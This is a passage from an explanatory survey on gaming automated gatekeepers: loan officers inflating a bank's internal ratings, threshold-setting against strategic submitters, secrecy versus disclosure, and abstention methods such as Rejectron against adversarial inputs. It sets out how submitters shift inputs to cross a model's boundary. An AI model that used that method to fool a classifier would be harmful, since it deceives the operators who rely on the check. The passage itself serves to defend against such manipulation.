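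On January 1, 2009, worried about the economy, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11. It left the officers' targets unchanged. The extra attempts moved with the cut-off:

| Rating at first attempt | Average attempts before 2009 (cut-off 14) | Average attempts from 2009 (cut-off 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
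| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

The number of attempts jumped between ratings 14 and 15 before the change, and between 11 and 12 afterwards. Customers rated 12 had needed no special effort in 2008, when the system accepted them.

In one example from May 2009, a customer who wanted €4,000 and had debts of €23,000 was rated 12, one notch short of the 11 needed for approval. The loan officer raised the monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, which made no difference, and then cut the debts to €10,000, which gave an 11. Next the officer tried debts of €19,000, got a 12 again, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The five attempts took 13 minutes. Lowd and Meek's attacker looks for the boundary in much the same way.

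About 35,000 applications failed at the first attempt, and 15.8% of these eventually passed the cut-off. The ratings improved mainly through the financial figures, which officers could easily alter. The external credit score and the customer's history with the bank barely changed.

At the cut-off, loans that took many attempts defaulted more often than other loans with the same final rating. This suggests that the changes were not all honest corrections, though some may have been. Before 2009, 12.2% of loans with a final rating of 14 defaulted within a year if they had taken more than two attempts, compared with 7.1% of the others. After the cut-off changed, the gap appeared at 11, where the rates were 10.1% and 7.8%. Berg and colleagues found no significant gap at other ratings. Across all loans, an increase of one standard deviation (1.63 attempts) was associated with a 10% to 15% higher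 default rate in relative terms, after they controlled for differences between loans, customers and officers. Defaults were also more common when the attempts were close together and when the officer had reduced the figures for debts or costs.

The bank's risk managers checked for manipulation by periodically examining the documents behind a random sample of loans, so an officer who invented figures risked being caught. But these checks came after the bank had made the loans, and an officer could understate a customer's debts just by leaving some out, while claiming extra income required a document to prove it. The data don't show how much more manipulation there would have been without the checks.

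*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, adds that manipulation was widespread among officers and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

In a deferral scheme, human reviewers would judge borderline cases, but no human did so at the bank. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examines small-business lending in which credit officers had to approve the ratings that loan officers proposed. These loan officers also inflated ratings, but the credit officers expected this and partly reversed it. A gatekeeper with a fixed threshold doesn't correct for inflated submissions, and no human reviews those above the threshold.

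### Does secrecy help?

The bank's officers saw every rating they got. Telling submitters as little as possible may not make an operator safer. Hardt and colleagues warned in *Strategic Classification* that secrecy "is not a robust solution", since outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. Later work compares outcomes when submitters know the rule and when they have to guess it.

Ghalme and colleagues consider an operator whose rule already allows for gaming, for instance by setting a higher bar. They define the price of opacity as the error rate when submitters respond to their guess of the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. Small mistakes in guessing can make this difference large. Suppose the bar is at 70 and submitters can raise their score by up to 10 points. If they know the bar, everyone who starts at 60 or above passes. If they believe it is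 at 69, everyone who starts between 60 and 70 fails, because those below 69 stop at 69 and the rest see no need to move. If they believe it is at 71, only those who start between 60 and 61 lose out, because they think they cannot reach it.

Ghalme and colleagues also simulated applicants using 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the error rate when each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, and still added about 4 points when each had seen 4,096.

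Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, everyone whose outcome changes because of secrecy would have passed under a known rule and fails under a hidden one. If the rule stays the same, secrecy therefore never adds a false approval, but it does cause good submissions to fail. When applicants had little information, the classifier refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a known rule, and people with few connections to learn from fared worst. In a deferral scheme, these applicants would go to human reviewers, so secrecy would lengthen the review queue.

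*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gets a similar result for submitters who have beliefs about where the threshold might be. When a single score measures quality, keeping the threshold secret never leads to more false approvals than revealing it, but revealing it minimizes wrongful refusals.

In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, only submissions that start at 1.9 or above are good, and the threshold is 2. Approval is worth a move of up to 1. If submitters know the threshold, everyone above 1 moves to 2, and the classifier gets 45% of all cases wrong. If they instead believe there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, those below 1.8 go no further than 1.8. Going on to 2 would raise their perceived chance of approval by only 10 percentage points, which is worth the effort only to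 submitters already above 1.9. Only good submissions therefore reach 2, and the classifier makes no mistakes.

The advantage disappears if submitters can try twice. Someone who stops at 1.8 and gets no instant approval knows that the threshold is 2 and needs to move only another 0.2. Everyone who started above 0.9 found the move to 1.8 worthwhile, so they all end up at 2. The classifier then gets 50% of cases wrong, which is worse than if the operator had announced the threshold at the start.

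An operator can also publish a list of possible rules without revealing which one it uses. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, model submitters who change a submission only if the new version would pass under every rule on the list. On simulated data, a single disclosed rule designed to account for gaming was 88.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three. In their experiments, an intermediate amount of ambiguity typically gave the best results.

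If the operator hides only the threshold, the effect is limited and equivalent to making changes harder for submitters. Hiding how much each feature counts can do more, because submitters then have to satisfy several different demands at once, which may be feasible only for those who are already good. But this assumes that submitters want a guaranteed pass. Someone who can easily resubmit can instead gamble on meeting just one of the demands.

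Secrecy can also make it harder for the operator to learn. Shao and colleagues study an operator that keeps revising its rule while submitters know only the earlier versions. Submitters respond to an average of those versions, in which each counts γ times as much as the next. In the worst cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the operator's mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. In other cases, the factor is the number of different submissions that submitters can make look the same.

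Part of the reason is that submitters who know the rule leave their submission unchanged if they cannot get it approved, so the operator sees the original. Submitters who have to guess may change it anyway. These bounds count both wrongful refusals and false approvals. They assume that some rule would have judged every submission correctly and that the operator learns the right answer after each decision. A gatekeeper's operator learns the right answer for automatic approvals only if it audits them, so it has even less to learn from.

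Secrecy is therefore most useful against submitters who get one try and cannot share what they learn. The loan officers had unlimited tries and saw the result each time.

### The case for disclosure

Operators may have other reasons to prefer secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers can use the risk of gaming as an excuse to hide errors, bias or a lack of effort, and that regulators should not take claims about this risk at face value. They define gaming as only behaviour that wins an undeserved approval and harms society, which excludes using knowledge of the rule to become better qualified or to avoid an unjustified refusal.

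Honest submitters need to know the standard for both of those purposes. A programmer who doesn't know that a project requires tests won't write them, so a reviewer has to spend time asking for them. Ghalme and colleagues' results also raise a fairness concern, since people with well-informed friends can partly work out a secret rule and others can't.

Disclosure can also help the operator. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study of ride-hailing with simulated drivers, cites a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that disclosing an algorithm to strategic users often benefits the firm, though not necessarily the users. It also notes that none of the theory it reviews treats a rule as text that an agent can read and act on. An AI agent could apply a published rule to every submission it sends, with good or bad effects.

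An operator can publish some information about its gatekeeper and withhold the rest. According to Cofone and Strandburg, the people a system judges, the wider public and commercial competitors need different information. Error rates, and how they differ between groups, reveal little about how to pass. Cofone and Strandburg propose that large disparities in these rates should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the operator would have to rebut. A gatekeeper's published error rates would have to include its rate of false approvals, which the operator would need random audits to measure.

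Deferral makes partial disclosure easier to defend. The operator can publish the standard for a good submission and keep the approval threshold and the model's features private. A good submission that misses the threshold then goes to a reviewer who applies the published standard, so the submitter still gets approval, but later. This defence is weaker if human review takes months or reviewers are too busy to read carefully. The hidden threshold then largely determines who gets a fair decision, and submitters have a stronger claim to know where it is.

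## Where should the approval threshold go when submissions can be altered at a cost?

An operator that expects gaming should set the approval threshold above the real quality standard. The gap should equal the furthest that a submitter would find it worthwhile to move a bad submission. This keeps bad submissions out, but the operator has to know that distance, and honest submitters near the standard have to alter their submissions or wait for a reviewer.

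### A game in which the operator moves first

Hardt and colleagues model strategic classification as a game between Jury (here, the operator) and Contestant (the submitter). The operator publishes a rule, and after seeing it the submitter may change the input before submitting it, at a cost that depends on the change. The operator wants its verdicts to match the quality of the original inputs, while the submitter wants approval as long as it doesn't cost more than it is worth. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Because the operator commits first, it can work out how submitters would respond to each possible rule and choose the rule that does best after they respond.

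In the earlier example, a school counts the books in applicants' homes. Suppose that having 150 books does mark a promising applicant, that a book costs $10 and that admission is worth $1,000 to a family. If the bar is at 150, every family with between 50 and 150 books buys enough to reach it. If the bar is at 250, families with fewer than 150 books don't try, because they would have to spend more than $1,000. Families with more than 150 buy any they still need. The school then admits the same children it would have admitted with a bar at 150 if nobody had gamed the rule.

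This shift works because only the cost of the books matters. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable. In the simplest case, every input has a price, and moving to another input costs the difference in price, or nothing if the new one is cheaper. They prove that the best rule in this case is a threshold on the price. For each labelled example, their algorithm finds the highest threshold the example could profitably reach and counts the errors that would result if everyone within reach of that threshold moved to it. It then picks the threshold with the fewest errors.

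The experiment used 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. Removing a link hurts a spammer more than changing the length of the text, so the experiment set the cost of removing a link ten times as high. Although the algorithm was deliberately given slightly wrong costs, it still beat a standard classifier once the simulated spammers gamed the system even a little.

Few real costs are separable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that if costs are separable, then for any two inputs, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. That isn't true of a code change with tests but no documentation and another with documentation but no tests, because turning either into the other takes work. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every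 case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore defines a less demanding target, a strategic local optimum.

### Adding a deferral band

In that game, the operator can only approve or reject. Alkarmi and colleagues let it abstain as well. If a submitter's original version is x and they send z, they gain

U = f(z) · r(z) − γ · dist(z, x).

Here f(z) is 1 if the classifier labels z good, and r(z) is 1 if the system decides instead of abstaining. The submitter gains 1 only if both are 1. The last term is the cost of altering the submission, which grows with the distance between the original and altered versions. The operator loses 1 for each wrong decision and c for each abstention, as in Chow's rule.

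Alkarmi and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and ask when the operator should abstain. They prove that the best abstention rule never leaves the operator worse off than not abstaining. They also show that the operator can keep using Chow's rule on inputs the classifier judges bad, because nobody alters a submission to get a bad verdict and those inputs are therefore in their original form. Only the inputs judged good need a different rule. If those inputs are in fact more likely to be good than the ones judged bad, the operator should abstain on them at least as often as Chow's rule would.

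The earlier example gives a threshold, which these theorems do not. In that example, quality is spread evenly from −2 to 2, and anything above 0 is good. The system approves scores of T or more, rejects scores of −T or less, and abstains in between. Changing a submission costs γ times the square of the distance moved, so submitters will move at most K = 1/√γ.

If the operator sets T equal to K, everyone with a good submission gets approved and nobody else can profitably reach the threshold. The system abstains on submissions between −K and 0, which make up K/4 of the total, so the operator loses cK/4. Without abstention, the same submitters would raise their submissions to 0 and get approved, for a loss of K/4. With K = 1 and c = 0.2, the loss is 0.05 with abstention and 0.25 without.

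T = K is the best choice when c is below 0.5 and K is below 2. Lowering T by a small step saves two steps' worth of reviews, because the range of submissions awaiting review shrinks at both ends. But it also admits one step's worth of bad submissions, so it is worthwhile only if two reviews cost more than one error. When c is above 0.5, the best threshold is K/2. Everyone between −K/2 and K/2 then moves up to the threshold, which leaves nobody to review. The threat of abstention still deters submitters below −K/2, even though no reviews take place.

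| K | Best threshold | Loss with abstention (c = 0.2) | Loss without abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Above 4 | Any | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Once K exceeds 2, the operator cannot raise the threshold far enough, because no score is higher than 2. When K exceeds 4, submitters can profitably alter even the worst submission to get the top score, so abstention has no benefit.

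Between those values, abstention can increase total gaming by people with bad submissions. With K = 3, those between −1 and 0 move up to 2, an average distance of 2.5. Without abstention, everyone between −2 and 0 would move up to 0, an average distance of 1. With abstention, half as many people game the system, but they move 2.5 times as far on average, so the total is 25% higher.

### How much of the gain comes from abstaining?

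Abstention is guaranteed not to hurt if the operator chooses the best rule, because never abstaining is one of the options. A badly chosen threshold can still increase the loss. Suppose K and c are both 0.5 and the operator sets T at 1. Submitters between 0.5 and 1 move up to 1, and the system abstains on everyone between −1 and 0.5. That is three-eighths of all submissions, so the loss is 0.1875, compared with 0.125 without abstention and 0.0625 with T at 0.5.

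The comparison also overstates the benefit of abstention, because the classifier without abstention must keep its approval bar at 0. If the operator could raise the bar to K and reject everything below it, everyone with a good submission would move up to K, nobody else would, and the loss would be zero. Abstaining only between 0 and K would also bring the loss to zero. Most of the drop from 0.25 to 0.05 therefore comes from raising the approval bar, which an operator can do without reviewers.

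Reviewers help when some honest submitters don't alter their submissions, perhaps because they don't know the threshold or think altering them is wrong. Suppose K is 1 and half of the submitters between 0 and 1 leave their submissions unchanged. A threshold of 1 with no review rejects all of these unchanged submissions, for a loss of 0.125. Sending them to reviewers reduces the loss to 0.025. Reviewers also help when the score measures quality unreliably. Alkarmi and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to the labels. The best threshold was still consistently higher with gaming than without it, but at high noise levels abstention did little to reduce the harm from gaming.

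The result for K above 4 has a similar limitation. The system always decides on submissions that score 2, and when changes are that easy, everyone scores 2. An operator who switched off automatic approval and sent everything to people would lose only c, or 0.2 in the table, which is less than the loss at the best threshold once K exceeds 2.5.

The operator also has to estimate K. If it sets T at 1 because it believes K is 1, but K is really 1.5, everyone between −0.5 and 0 gets a false approval and selective risk is 20%. If it sets T at 2 when K is 1, there are no false approvals, but three-quarters of all submissions go to people. Both mistakes raise the loss to 0.15, but an operator with a limit on selective risk should prefer to overestimate K if it has enough reviewers.

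### What a raised threshold does to honest submitters

In the worked case with K = 1, half of the good submissions score between 0 and 1, and their submitters have to alter them to get approved even though the work is already good. With squared costs, these submitters spend a third of the value of approval on average, and those closest to 0 spend nearly all of it.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden of a rule, defined as the average cost that people who deserve approval would have to bear to get it. In the worked case, it rises from zero to a sixth of the value of approval when the operator moves the bar from 0 to 1. Milli and colleagues study operators that can only approve or reject, and assume that changes cost more the further they raise a submission's apparent chance of being good. As the bar rises from the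 level that would be best without gaming, accuracy increases up to a point and then declines, while the burden never falls. They prove that any rule more accurate under gaming than the unraised bar also has a higher social burden.

A threshold can impose costs on qualified people even when it makes no mistakes. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example with scores from 1 to 100, where people with 50 or more are qualified and each extra point costs a third of the value of approval. A threshold of 52 classifies everyone correctly. People with 49 would need three more points, which would cost as much as approval is worth, so they don't try. But people with 50 or 51 have to bear the cost of extra points that reveal nothing new about them.

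Milli and colleagues argue that most operators should choose a threshold between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy. One of their examples is an aid organisation after a disaster. People in need may find it very hard to change how they appear in the data, but false claims use up scarce supplies. They also suggest raising the threshold gradually, because submitters take time to learn how to game a new rule, and until they do, a high threshold burdens honest people to prevent gaming that hasn't started.

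The burden may be heavier for some groups than for others. If changes cost one group twice as much as another with the same range of quality, the first group's burden is twice as high, and the gap widens as the threshold rises. The gap can also widen when changes cost everyone the same. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Under a simple model of what it costs to raise a score, each increase in the lending threshold added more to the burden on black borrowers than to the burden on white borrowers.

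### If human review is worth something to the submitter

Deferral could relieve this burden, because a reviewer can still approve good submissions that fall below the threshold. But in the model by Alkarmi and colleagues, a submitter whose case goes to a reviewer gets nothing, as if the system had rejected it. The calculation below adds a value for deferral and is not one of their results.

Suppose approval is worth 1 and deferral is worth v, between 0 and 1. Someone whose submission would go to a reviewer gains only 1 − v by moving up to the threshold. Covering a distance d still costs d²/K², so the move is worthwhile only if

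d < K · √(1 − v).

For a good submission, v is high if reviewers are accurate and quick. If they approve 95% of good submissions and the delay removes about 5% of the value, v is about 0.9, and submitters will move only 0.32 K instead of K. Moderately good review has a limited effect because the distance depends on the square root of 1 − v. Submitters still move half of K when v is 0.75, and the distance falls to a tenth of K only when v reaches 0.99.

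For a bad submission, v is the chance that a reviewer wrongly approves it. If that chance is 5%, the distance is still 0.97 K. Better review therefore removes most of honest submitters' reason to alter their work, but it has little effect on the people the threshold is meant to stop, so the operator cannot lower the threshold just because its reviewers have improved.

In the worked case with K = 1, T = 1 and c = 0.2, suppose deferral is worth 0.9 to people with good submissions and nothing to others. Only people between 0.68 and 1 still move up to the threshold. Everyone between 0 and 0.68 waits for a reviewer, so the human queue grows from 25% to 42% of all submissions, and the operator's loss rises from 0.05 to 0.084. The average burden on good submissions, including the delay, falls from 0.17 to 0.04. The operator now reviews submissions that honest submitters previously altered to avoid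 the queue.

Good review can also make selective risk look worse. If K is really 1.5 and the threshold is still at 1, the same people between −0.5 and 0 get false approvals, but fewer good submissions get approved automatically, so selective risk rises from 20% to 25%.

If the gatekeeper also rejects submissions, submitters can game the rejection threshold too. Someone whose bad submission would be rejected gains v by getting it to a reviewer, and will move it by up to K · √v to do so. If reviewers have a 5% chance of making a mistake (v = 0.05) and K = 1, that distance is 0.22, which would add almost 6% of all submissions to the review queue. A gatekeeper that never rejects avoids this problem, but its reviewers have to read every bad submission anyway.

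### Approving some submissions at random

A fixed threshold encourages gaming because a small change in score can turn certain rejection into certain approval. Braverman and Garg study rules that approve with a probability between 0 and 1. In one example, half of the applicants score 1 and are unqualified, the other half score 2 and are qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 costs half the value of approval. Any fixed rule gets half of the cases wrong, because if a score of 2 guarantees approval, everyone will have a 2. A rule that always approves a 2 and approves a 1 half of the time does better. Moving up then raises the chance of approval by 0.5, which is worth no more than the move costs, so everyone keeps their original score and the rule gets 75% of cases right.

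Half of the unqualified applicants still get approved, which would exceed any safety limit. An operator with reviewers can do better by automatically approving a random half of the applicants who score 2 and sending everyone else to the reviewers. Raising a score from 1 to 2 still adds only 0.5 to the chance of automatic approval, so no applicant with a 1 does it. There are no false approvals, but coverage is only 25%.

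Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on altering their inputs. They prove a more general result: for a broad set of costs, some rule that gives nobody a reason to alter their inputs achieves the highest possible efficiency. The operator can build such a rule by raising the chance of approval so gradually as inputs improve that the gain from altering an input never exceeds the cost.

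For example, suppose scores are again spread evenly from −2 to 2, and raising a score by one point costs as much as approval is worth. The chance of automatic approval could rise steadily from 0% at a score of 0 to 100% at a score of 1. Half of the submissions in that range, an eighth of the total, would go to reviewers, and nobody would alter their work. With a fixed threshold at 1, every submitter in that range would alter their work, spending half the value of approval on average.

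The proof requires that making a change all at once never costs more than making it in stages. The squared costs in the model by Alkarmi and colleagues break this condition. Moving one point in ten equal steps would cost a tenth as much as moving it all at once. Very small changes cost almost nothing, so submitters would edge upwards however gradually the chance of approval rose.

Even with suitable costs, the operator will be tempted to abandon a random rule. Once nobody games the scores, the operator could make fewer mistakes by approving everyone above the real standard. Submitters who expect that will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. They suggest making the scores noisier, for example by restricting the information the operator receives, because that is easier to stick to than ignoring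 information it already has. Random rules also fail if submitters can resubmit until they get lucky, so the operator has to make one random draw for each submission and keep the result for later drafts.

### Who still submits

These calculations all assume that everyone submits, but Horowitz and colleagues study a setting where people can choose not to. In their model, a classifier screens job applicants, and those who pass take an accurate but demanding test, such as a trial period. Candidates don't know whether they would pass either stage, only the classifier's precision for their group, which is the share of qualified people among those it lets through. They apply only if this precision is at least as high as the cost of the test, measured as a fraction of what the job is worth. If the test costs 0.7 and a group's precision is 0.65, nobody in that group applies, including those who would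 have got the job.

A stricter threshold usually raises precision, so in this model it can attract more applicants. The drug companies in earlier examples knew the quality of their own products, so a stricter standard instead deterred those with weak products. An operator therefore needs to know how much submitters know about the quality of their own submissions before it can predict who will respond to a higher threshold.

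An operator can also appear more accurate by discouraging people from applying, because qualified people who stay away don't count as errors. Horowitz and colleagues simulated applications using a public dataset with four racial groups. When the test cost 0.7, a classifier trained without regard to who would apply was 85.2% accurate on its applicants, who came from three of the four groups on average. A classifier trained to be accurate on whoever applied reached 91.1%, but only 1.1 groups applied on average.

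Slow review of deferred submissions could also deter honest people. Someone with a good but borderline submission will not submit it if a deferral isn't worth the work of preparing it. A low selective risk and a short queue may then partly reflect honest people giving up.

### Can the operator learn the rule from data?

An operator has to find a good rule from a limited number of examples, and gaming can make this harder. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) proves that gaming can even make an easy learning problem impossible. The proof uses a set of rules with a VC dimension of 1. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible combination of verdicts, and when it is low, a few examples are enough. Once every input can move by a fixed distance, the VC dimension becomes infinite, so no finite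 number of examples is enough.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. Each rule has its own subset of the whole numbers 1 to n and approves one point just above each number in that subset. Each rule uses a different offset, so a single approved example reveals the offset and therefore the whole rule.

Once submitters can move by a third, someone at 3⅓ can get approved under every rule whose selection includes 3, whatever the offset. The operator can no longer learn the offset from approvals, and outcomes near 3 give no information about outcomes near 4. The operator therefore needs examples near every number, so if n has no limit, no amount of data is enough.

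Nobody would design a gatekeeper like that. Filmus and colleagues also prove that learning remains possible if arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the rules and the changes submitters can make. This covers linear rules and the usual types of neural networks. A threshold on a single score is especially easy to learn, because gaming only shifts it to another threshold. In practice, an operator is more likely to misjudge how much submitters can alter their submissions than to encounter a case where learning is impossible.

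### Rewarding improvement

An operator who raises the threshold to counter gaming assumes that a bad submission stays bad after its submitter changes it. If some changes are real improvements, the operator may turn away submissions that have become good. Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average quality after submitters respond to a rule, minus the average before. To predict improvement, an operator needs to know what submitters will change and how those changes affect quality.

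The operator has to know how hard it is to change the features, as well as whether the rule uses features that cause quality. In an example by Miller and colleagues, one feature raises quality, and quality raises a second feature. The first could be hours of practice and the second a test score. The rule looks only at the test score, which people can also raise by cramming. If practising makes cramming easier, people do both and their quality improves. If neither affects how hard the other is, they only cram. If each makes the other harder, they practise less than before and their quality falls. The rule and the causes of quality are the same in all three cases, and only how hard the changes are differs.

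Those costs are hard to know without understanding the causes. Milli and colleagues and Braverman and Garg both assume that scores indicating higher quality are harder to reach. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing costs with this property is as hard as working out which features cause which. The assumption may be wrong even for a single score. For example, a programmer can raise test coverage, the share of the code that tests run, by writing tests that check nothing, and this may take less work than writing a smaller number of useful tests.

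If the operator knows which actions improve a submission, a higher threshold can encourage them. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), people can manipulate their score, improve, or do nothing. Improving costs more than manipulating but tends to raise the score more, and the effects of both are uncertain.

Suppose that manipulation costs 0.2 of the value of approval and adds 0 to 10 points, while improvement costs 0.5 and adds 0 to 20, with every amount in each range equally likely. Someone d points short of the threshold, where d is at most 10, passes with probability 1 − d/10 after manipulating and 1 − d/20 after improving. People less than 6 points short do better by manipulating, those between 6 and 10 points short do better by improving, and the rest give up.

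If the operator raises the threshold by 6 points, people who were up to 4 points short are now 6 to 10 points short, so they improve instead of manipulating. Those who were 4 to 10 points short give up. Some who used to pass are now less than 6 points short and start manipulating, but many of them were already qualified. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find a similar pattern in their general model, where an operator that anticipates these responses sets a stricter threshold. This leads unqualified people to improve, while qualified people who fall short can still pass by manipulating.

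This result depends on the assumption that everyone who chooses to improve becomes qualified. For a gatekeeper that reviews code, that would mean everyone who puts in the extra work ends up with a good change. The operator could test this by announcing different requirements to randomly chosen groups of submitters and having reviewers compare the quality of their submissions.

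## Can abstaining protect against submissions made to deceive the model?

Strategic classification relies on submissions being difficult or expensive to change. If a submitter can turn any submission into any other with almost no effort or expense, no approval threshold deters anyone, and the operator has to hope that the model abstains when someone tries to deceive it. Even then, abstaining can keep errors rare if a fairly simple rule separates good submissions from bad ones and the system either judges submissions in batches or keeps learning from its mistakes. A fixed model that judges each submission on its own gains much less from abstaining.

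### Why high confidence is not a safeguard

The model calculates its confidence from the submission, so a submitter can influence that confidence by changing the submission. Suppose a model adds up 1,000 features, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and treats the total as the logarithm of the odds that the submission is good. A total of −5 then means a 0.7% chance of being good, and a total of 5 means 99.3%. A submitter can move a submission from −5 to 5 by shifting each feature by only 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total.

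If the model could not abstain, a shift of just over 0.005 per feature would be enough, because the total would only have to pass 0. Requiring 99% confidence nearly doubles the change a submitter has to make, which is little help if submitters can change the features freely. A separate detector for suspicious submissions has the same weakness because it also calculates its score from the submission, so the submitter has to satisfy two scores instead of one.

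### Judging a whole batch at once

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first general guarantee against arbitrary inputs. The system has n labelled submissions from an honest population and a batch of n new, unlabelled ones. An attacker who knows the training data, the model and the algorithm can replace any number of the new submissions with anything. The system then chooses which submissions in the batch to judge.

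The algorithm, Rejectron, starts by training an ordinary classifier. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on every training submission but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the batch. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again among the remaining submissions. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so the search ends within 1/ε rounds.

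The correct rule is itself a possible rival, because it agrees with the classifier on the training submissions. If the classifier were still wrong on more than ε of the batch, the search would therefore find a rival and continue. Once it stops, errors make up at most ε of the batch, whatever the attacker sent. The algorithm also never abstains on a training submission. New honest submissions come from the same population, so it can rarely abstain on those either. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of honest submissions it wrongly refuses to judge is at most

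(1/n) · [ (2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ].

Here d is the VC dimension of the set of possible rules. With d = 10 and δ = 0.1%, the formula gives these limits:

| Labelled submissions, and batch size | Honest submissions deferred if errors are at most 1% | Limit on both rates if the operator makes them equal |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 35% | 5.9% |
| 1 million | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 million | 0.5% | 0.7% |

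Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules no algorithm can do much better, because the sum of the two rates shrinks no faster than √(d/n). Halving that sum takes about four times as much labelled and unlabelled data.

The system needs the whole batch because an attacker who finds a single error can repeat it thousands of times. Each copy looks like an ordinary submission on its own, so the repetition is visible only across the batch. In one test, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten letters, found one misread image of each letter, and added 3,000 nearly identical copies of each image to the test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but judges each image separately, abstained on 24% of this set and had an error rate of 77%. On ordinary letters, it abstained on 21% and had an error rate of 0.02%. A simple version of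 the batch method trained a second model to tell the test images from the training images and abstained on the test images that stood out. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and abstained on few ordinary images.

The guarantee is weaker than a limit on selective risk, because it limits errors as a share of the whole batch. If the system judges only a fifth of the submissions, an error limit of 1% allows 5% of its decisions to be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many of the attacker's submissions go to reviewers.

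Its most demanding assumption is that one rule from a known set gives the right answer for every submission, including altered ones. A padded CV that looks exactly like a skilled applicant's breaks this assumption, as it did for El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even if the best rule is wrong on only up to 1% of submissions in both the old and new populations, no algorithm can guarantee that both rates stay below about 3.5%.

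### Judging submissions one at a time

Many gatekeepers must decide on each submission before the next arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of honest submissions into which an attacker can insert any number of others. The system receives the correct answer after each decision but no information about which submissions were honest. Every wrong verdict counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only if the submission was honest.

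Suppose every submission has a score, and the good ones are those above an unknown bar. The system remembers the highest score that turned out to be bad and the lowest that turned out to be good, and abstains only between them, so it never misjudges a submission. An attacker can send any number of submissions into this gap, but the gap narrows each time the system learns whether one was good. After n honest submissions, the chance that the next honest one falls in the gap is on the order of 1/n. The expected number of wrong abstentions on honest submissions is therefore at most 2 log T over T submissions, or about 28 in a million. If the system had to judge every submission, the attacker could keep aiming at the gap and cause repeated mistakes.

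With more complicated rules, a system that abstains whenever it has any doubt could abstain on nearly everything, so it has to risk some mistakes. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best method so far for an operator that knows the honest population. The system tracks a number Θ, which measures how much the remaining candidate rules could disagree about honest submissions. For each new submission, it calculates what Θ would become if the answer were "good" and if it were "bad". If both values exceed three-quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave Θ larger, so a mistake always reduces Θ by at least a quarter.

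Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)^d, where β is a setting the operator chooses, and it never falls below 1. After M mistakes,

1 ≤ (3/4)^M · (1 + β)^d, so M ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

An honest submission rarely leaves both values large, and the expected number of wrong abstentions is at most 2T/β. With d = 10, a million submissions and β equal to T, the system makes at most 480 mistakes and is expected to abstain wrongly at most twice. The original bounds by Goel and colleagues were about 1,380 mistakes and 60 wrong abstentions.

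These figures require the operator to know the honest population in great detail. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that the obvious way of estimating the original method's quantities would need a number of samples that grows like T raised to a multiple of d. They also prove that an operator without this knowledge must expect on the order of √T errors and wrong abstentions, even with a very simple set of rules.

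In rough outline, the proof divides a million submissions into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block has its own 1,000 types of submission, only one of which is good, and the system cannot tell which until that type appears. One randomly chosen block is honest and the attacker wrote the others, but all the blocks look equally plausible. If the system calls a new type bad, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If it abstains, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of abstaining on the honest block. Either choice adds about a thousandth of an error, which over a million submissions adds up to on the order of 1,000 errors.

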